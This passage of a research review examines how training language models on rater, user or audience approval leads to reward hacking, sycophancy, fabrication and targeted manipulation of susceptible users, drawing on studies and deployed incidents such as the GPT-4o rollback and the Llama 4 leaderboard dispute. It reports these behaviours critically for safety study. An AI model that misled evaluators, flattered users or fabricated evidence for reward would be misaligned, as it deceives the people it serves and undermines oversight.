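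This forecast came from watching raters at work, which takes fewer resources than training a model. It would have been hard to make from the bias catalogue, which has no entry for writing too few tests, or from preference data, which record what raters chose but not how they checked. An ordinary reward model can absorb a habit like writing too few tests from raters' verdicts without anyone noticing.

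### What the replication found

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll described their attempt to build on the published code. When they repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

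The cause seemed to be missing text. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. In most cases, therefore, the policy could only guess the answer and argue well for it, and the reward model couldn't have recognised the right answer.

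Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

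This reversal fits the earlier argument that when a policy can't produce the right answer, it can gain only through presentation. The original question-answering results are therefore evidence of what training does when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the truth, but not of how often that happens in practice.

The replication is less clear about what caused the original result. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking didn't return, so the new model or the new prompts must have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues also count a rising score as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. This excludes a rising score with flat accuracy, which would resemble the original human results, in which approval rose and correctness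 hardly changed.

They didn't repeat the human evaluation either, so nobody knows how the repaired training affects the false positive rate. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it lacked the passage too.

The critics examined the programming task only briefly. The study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit might have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for why the programs became harder to read. Still, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems accounted for most of the programming result. That result holds up better than the other half of the original study, but it has fewer evaluators and weaker statistics.

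The original researchers replied that the flawed supervision was intentional. They said they withheld long passages from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have enough time to check them. They added that popular training software often truncates text, that smaller companies may face the same limits, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

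The argument about raters is partly reasonable, but a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, and the reward model could not. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so readers could hardly have recognised the problem. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed systems.

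### When persuasion makes judges more accurate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and found that more persuasive models can make judges more accurate. Two copies of a model debated, each arguing for an assigned answer. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations from it, which software had checked. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

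The researchers made arguments more persuasive mainly through best-of-N selection, using a preference model to score up to 32 versions of each argument. They did not train the models to be more persuasive. As persuasiveness rose, language-model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help.

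There is less evidence that persuasiveness itself helps human judges. People were less accurate in a separate test with two weaker debaters than they were with the strong ones, but the two tests used different models and questions. People were also about equally accurate with either of the weaker debaters, although the model judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them, which is another reason not to rely on simulated raters alone.

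Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used training instead of selection. Their judge was a language model fitted to human verdicts. The table compares the results on questions about passages.

| Study | Source of optimization | Judges | One-sided argument | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training | People | Accuracy fell 7 to 16 points | Not tested |
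| Khan and colleagues | Selection | Language models | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Language model | No clear change | Accuracy rose 4 points |

The opponent seems to account for much of the difference. In a debate, optimization strengthens both sides, so accuracy depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess. The model with the correct answer wins 64% of debates if it leads by 100 points and 76% if it leads by 200. More persuasive models had larger leads when they argued for the correct answer. When a lone consultant argues for the wrong answer, no opponent counters its gains in persuasiveness.

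The full story and checked quotations were not enough to protect judges, since consultants had both and still misled judges more as they became more persuasive. The checked quotations did help, because judges were less accurate without them in both conditions. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than those who also read the arguments, so the prose was helping the wrong side. By contrast, the policy that Wen and colleagues trained could invent its evidence, and an evaluator had to search the passage to discover this.

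Part of the harm in consultancy came from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. In the earlier study, the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained a less agreeable judge, and more persuasive consultants neither helped nor hurt its accuracy.

They also measured several possible benefits of debate separately. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and showing it both cases side by side raised it to 75%. Full debate reached 77%. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to both cases, and little from the debaters' replies to each other.

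After training, the debater used 96% more quoted words, while the consultant used 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. The debater's gains carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges' win rates. For the consultant, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of its tricks worked mainly on the judge it had trained against, and so exploited flaws in a reward model rather than a weakness that human raters would share.

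Khan and colleagues also read all 161 wrong human verdicts and classified their causes, allowing more than one per verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts on consultants, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the model. The judge had been too trusting in only 14%. In debate, the most common cause, at 67%, was that the model with the correct answer chose its quotations poorly. People in these experiments mostly lacked information, so a list of cognitive biases would have been little help in predicting their mistakes.

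Debate might still fail under heavy training. Picking the best of 16 arguments corresponds to a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, and reinforcement learning can produce a much larger one.

### Outputs that become harder to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also had people judge a model at several stages of training. The judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct final answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

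That training didn't use raters' approval, so the drop in accuracy wasn't an exploit of human judgement. The reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the solution. The unreadable programs in the study by Wen and colleagues might have a similar origin, because their programming reward didn't depend on readability either. Their control experiment is some evidence against this, since evaluators became better calibrated when the policy had to pass every official test.

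Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether a small language model could stand in for human judges. They trained the small model, called a verifier, to recognise correct solutions, using about a thousandth of the main model's computing power. They then rewarded the main model for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and repeated the process over several rounds. In later rounds, the errors were subtler and people caught fewer of them. The verifier gave some indication of which wrong solutions would fool people, but the researchers warn that the human data came from a pilot study with design flaws.

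In the version closest to RLHF, the model earned reward only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solution was right. Human accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round. These data also came from a flawed pilot, so they can't settle whether a small verifier is useful for predicting human error.

More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tried to make the policy's behaviour depend on how careful its evaluator is by labelling training examples with the evaluator's strictness. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time when the label indicated a strict evaluator, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, though three of the nine runs kept the original sycophancy. It wrongly agreed more often as the labels indicated more lenient evaluators. A developer who knew which raters were careless could use such labels to see how the policy behaves with them.

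The human evaluations in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a newer model. In a better test of forecasting, researchers would first observe how raters check outputs and publish a prediction of which errors the raters will miss. They would then use those raters' judgements to train a policy that has all the information it needs, and measure the false positive rate for each type of error before and after training.

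## Experiments that train models against users and audiences

Paid raters follow written instructions and usually have no stake in the outputs they compare. Users, by contrast, judge replies in their own conversations, often with a thumbs-up or a heart, and want something from the exchange, such as a booking, a purchase or reassurance. Developers want this feedback because it is free and reflects what their customers like.

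User feedback also gives a policy more to exploit than paid raters' feedback does. The conversation reveals the user's opinions, mood and plans, but a policy usually has no information about the particular paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that policies become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as is normal with user feedback. Some users are also easier to sway than others, so a policy can earn more reward by treating them differently.

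### Users who reward harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained policies on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation where they expected harmful behaviour to emerge.

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
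| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of her sight | To claim success or talk her out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The policy was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers trained the policy toward replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations. At first, the policy behaved well in almost all cases, but it learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds. Larger models from another developer, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

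In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% did, the policy still learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the policy could target them without those hints.

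To see why such a small minority can be enough, suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement a reward of 1 and sound advice a reward of 0, while all other users do the opposite. If the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement averages 0.02 and advice averages 0.98, so training removes encouragement. If it can, it gets a reward of 1 from everyone by encouraging susceptible users and advising the rest. The susceptible share then mainly affects how long the policy takes to learn this. Forecasters therefore need to check whether conversations show which users are susceptible, because they would miss the exploit if they looked only at average ratings.

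Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the policy's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since a policy trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model.

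They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the policy stopped lying about the ticket and learned to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. A level 3 forecast for the unfiltered training would have been wrong about the behaviour once the developer added the filter.

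The researchers had named the weaknesses beforehand: a liking for validation, short-sightedness, and ignorance of what the chatbot does out of sight. But they built these weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment can't measure how common they are among real users. The more informative results are how small a minority the policy could find and how it got around the filter.

### Hearts from real users

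Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a policy on feedback from real users of the company's chatbot (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the policy on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

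| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model gave farewells credit for hearts that users may have left because the conversation was ending anyway. The users made no mistake, so no list of cognitive biases would have pointed to this exploit, but a count of the words in replies with hearts could have supported a level 3 forecast. Han and colleagues report the count to explain what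 they had already seen.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the same problem with thumbs-up ratings in a later production system. It reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also tend to rate the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, so a reward model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

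### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. Training reinforced the version that the majority chose.

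The table shows results for a variant in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for product misrepresentation or disinformation. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
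| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Faults became more common in five of the six cases, but the paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look worse than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand.

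The extra faults were too few to explain the gain in sales. Even if each one had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, extra faults explain at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained with its social media posts. Unless the checks missed most of the deception, the trained models won mainly for other reasons, which El and Zou did not identify.

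Llama's training on the sales task also worked on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou then repeated the training with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not rise on average. Predicting which faults will grow may therefore depend on details of the audience.

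El and Zou chose which faults to look for but didn't name a human weakness that would cause them. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they lacked information rather than showing a cognitive bias. When a pitch called a phone case "silicone", for example, they couldn't know that the description it was based on mentioned no material. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

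### Ratings before and after the consequences

Shoppers may be pleased with a chatbot's advice until the product arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when they rate the advice after that. In its simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.

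A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers during training. It judged the assistant at the end of the conversation in the ordinary version, and in the hindsight version only after it had decided whether to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement.

The outcomes were simulated too, but they depended on the product, not on what the assistant had said about it. Exaggerating a television's resolution can raise a customer's hopes but doesn't change the television, so exaggeration earns less reward once the customer knows the outcome.

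The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scores −1 if the person buys a product that lacks the feature, 0 if she buys nothing and 1 if she buys the cheapest product that has it. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, if they had bought nothing. Yet they rated it about as highly as the other assistant until they learned the outcome.

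*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examined in more detail how the training affected the assistants' honesty. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The next table shows how often the assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training on immediate ratings.

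| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The description doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure indifference to truth, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. They then compared these beliefs with its claims:

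Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that claims match beliefs exactly or always reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and an index of 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the truth but, for the most part, had not become confused about it.

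The index can't fully separate indifference from a low threshold for saying yes. Suppose a speaker's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her index is 0.13 if she says yes whenever her belief is above 0.5, and 0.62 if she lowers that threshold to 0.05, although her beliefs determine every answer in both cases. The trained assistant may have moved partly toward a lower threshold, since it still answered yes less often when it had information that the feature was missing.

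Training also made paltering, or misleading people with true statements, more harmful. Paltering lowered the value of a customer's decision by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after, while unsupported claims lowered it by about 0.5 both times. Paltering became the most harmful tactic, and a customer who checked only whether each statement was true would have missed it.

Lang and colleagues had described this weakness a year earlier in their work on raters with a partial view. The result also fits the forecast, drawn from credit cards and gym contracts, that exploits will mostly involve problems that appear after the rating. But the researchers designed the shop to have this gap, so the result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how common it is.

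### What persuaded people in political conversations

The largest experiment used people's changes of opinion as feedback. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

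The researchers tried two ways to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had the system write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

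This was best-of-N selection, so the reward model didn't change the policy itself, and reinforcement learning could apply much more pressure.

Each model also received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The next best instruction added 1.4 points. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Personalization, using people's earlier opinions and in some cases their demographic details, added only 0.4 points on average.

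The number of checkable claims accounted for much of the difference. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims also explained an estimated 44% of the variation in effects across all experimental conditions.

These results agree with the 233-person experiment, in which a list of manipulation tactics added almost nothing to an agent's influence. But the most effective instruction also came from research on persuasion. Psychologists had already named that approach and several less effective ones, and ranking them took an experiment, as it would for the biases in the catalogue.

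Personalization had only a small effect in the political conversations, probably because most people responded to much the same thing, so information about each person added little. In the experiment where Williams and colleagues found targeting, susceptible and ordinary users rewarded opposite replies, so the policy had to tell them apart.

Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62% accurate when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and use 22 claims per conversation. Of these, 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate,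 compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

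A model can present many facts, or sound confident, without being accurate. Both are sensible cues to rely on, and someone who can produce many relevant facts usually knows the subject. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a participant would have had about 20 seconds to check each claim.

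A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the role of quantity more directly. AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. After the researchers coached the debaters, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but it had no advantage when limited to human message lengths and writing speeds.

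The coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before. At 0.3 points per claim, they should have improved by about half a point. They improved by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of ±1.5 points, so the result is compatible with that estimate but also with no improvement.

### Fabrications that convinced a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with reinforcement learning to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, and a larger language model played the juror. The prosecutor was rewarded mainly for how much the juror's stated probability of convicting rose over three rounds.

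Against a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor achieved an average increase of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The prosecutors also went from making about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six.

To find out why, the researchers examined 8,800 sets of arguments and measured which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with a higher final probability of conviction, controlling for the strength of each case. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change her belief had some of the strongest associations, and training had amplified these strategies the most. Logical argument was also associated with a higher probability of conviction.

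The calculation resembles the covariance condition, which predicts that training will amplify behaviours associated with reward. It doesn't require a trained policy, so a developer could use it before training to make a level 3 forecast, but Wei and colleagues used it to explain a change they had already observed.

That forecast would apply to the simulated juror, but not necessarily to people. Fabrication was associated with greater persuasion in the trials, but not in the political conversations with real people. Fabrications from later in training were also easier for a fixed version of the model to recognise as false. Training may therefore have exploited the simulated juror's credulity in a way that would work less well on a human juror, though the researchers did not test this.

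Training also made the prosecutors worse at recognising fabricated claims, so not all their falsehoods were deliberate. But teaching them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed how many misaligned strategies they used. Penalising those strategies directly cut their use by more than half, but made the prosecutors considerably less persuasive. With the penalty, the juror's average shift grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with three quarters for the smallest prosecutor without it.

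Rewarding success doesn't always produce a measurable rise in deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of online reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors for 100 steps, but on a different task and with a different reward, so we can't tell from these two results whether a longer run would have changed the outcome.

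## Exploits seen in deployed systems

Williams and colleagues warned in 2024 that training on users' thumbs-up ratings could teach a model to please users in ways that harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using training that rewarded such ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, and then published two accounts of what happened.

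### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

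OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

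OpenAI trains its models on reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

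An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the existing rewards lower the score for agreeing with the user by a net 0.10, and each of three changes raises it by 0.05. The policy starts out agreeing in 20% of its replies. Training at β = 0.1 lowers that share to 8% with none of the changes and to 13% with any one of them. With two changes the share stays at 20%, and with all three it rises to 29%. A developer who tested each change alone would see agreement become rarer during training. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the increase, so none of them is the sole cause.

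OpenAI first blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May it instead described a combination of changes, and called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or the result of training with one change left out. The episode is therefore good evidence that optimizing for real users' approval can produce flattery, but only weak evidence of how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

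It is also unclear whether users made an error. They may have rewarded flattery because they enjoyed it, or because they mistook it for an honest opinion. The timing of thumbs-up ratings could also have given flattery undeserved credit, the problem that *CharacterFlywheel* describes.

### Why the warnings did not stop the release

OpenAI had plenty of general warning about sycophancy. Researchers had been measuring it since 2022, the company's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

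The checks that OpenAI did run gave mixed results:

| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |

The experts had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

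The user trial could not have established whether the update was sycophantic, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. These trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A better model should do well on these measures, but so should one that has learned to exploit users' approval. If both kinds of model would pass 90% of the time, passing doesn't help distinguish them. The experts' unease was more informative. If experts feel uneasy about 20% of good updates and 60% of sycophantic ones, their unease triples the odds that an update is sycophantic.

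These percentages are invented, and the real decision was harder. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd during development, so a company that blocked every odd-seeming update would release very little. A numerical test for sycophancy would have made the experts' concern easier to act on, but someone would first have had to decide to test for it.

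OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, much as Liang and colleagues did with hindsight ratings.

### Leaderboard votes and style

Developers also optimise for the votes of Chatbot Arena users, because those votes determine a public ranking that matters commercially.

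*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the ranking, tried to separate the content of replies from their presentation. LMSYS normally predicts votes with the same formula as a reward model, but with one strength per model instead of one score per output. The paper added a weighted term to this formula for each difference in style. For length, the difference is the gap between the two replies' lengths divided by their combined length, rescaled so that features can be compared. A reply of 520 tokens therefore counts as barely longer than one of 500, while a reply of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20.

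LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the replies that contained them. Movva and colleagues later found a substantial effect of formatting in Arena votes with length held constant, which suggests that the estimated effect depends on how researchers measure formatting.

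The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after correcting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Voters may still have been right about Grok-2-mini. LMSYS points out that length may correlate with real quality, for example when a reply works through its reasoning. In that case, the correction would penalise a model for being helpful.

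The formula can also miss features of style that nobody has listed. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added tone and emoji to it. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which a simple preference for cheerfulness wouldn't explain. Perhaps some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

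### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had not released to the public took second place on the leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version fell to fifth after the correction for style, and the public version entered at 32nd.

LMArena, the site's operator, published more than 2,000 of the contests. The version that competed wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

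Meta denied training on test questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta labelled its entry "Experimental". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the published results "were fudged a little bit", quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks.

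The correction for length and formatting accounts for only three places of the drop. When Arena also corrected for tone and emoji, the experimental version fell further. The remaining difference from the public version could come from other features of style or from better content. Scores in that part of the ranking were also close together, so a small difference in appeal could lower a model by many places. The case shows what a model tuned to win votes looked like, but not how Meta tuned it or how much reinforcement learning contributed.

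Developers can also optimise for votes by entering many versions of a model and keeping the best, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* calculates that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal opponent. That advantage would disappear as new votes arrived.

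That reply deals with luck, since new votes will correct the error if the versions are equally appealing and one scores well by chance. But if one version wins because it is longer or more cheerful, new voters will favour it for the same reason. LMArena attributes any larger gain to substantial improvements in the model, which assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on Arena data. Raising the share of that data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain is weak evidence about how human voters would respond. The objection is sound, especially as several experiments have found that AI judges and people reward different things. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the ranking and many of the researchers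 worked at Cohere, which enters models in it.

### How often models side with users

Arena voters mostly judge a reply and move on, but people who ask for personal advice may act on it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder describes one person who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user they had done nothing wrong and praised their intention to clean up.

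| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author was judged wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline claim is that models endorse users 49% more often than people do. This number appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which are differences in percentage points or, where there was no human figure, the models' own rates. It should not be read as a relative increase.

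The advice questions offer the fairest comparison. The researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers the forum had ruled against, so the human rate was zero by design. Another group of readers would surely have sided with a few of those writers. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion held with other human judgements. The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 advice questions remained.

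Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, gives the dates of the tests and the models. The version of GPT-4o they tested was from November 2024. Even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users far more often than people did, so the problem was common before the April update and not limited to OpenAI's models.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

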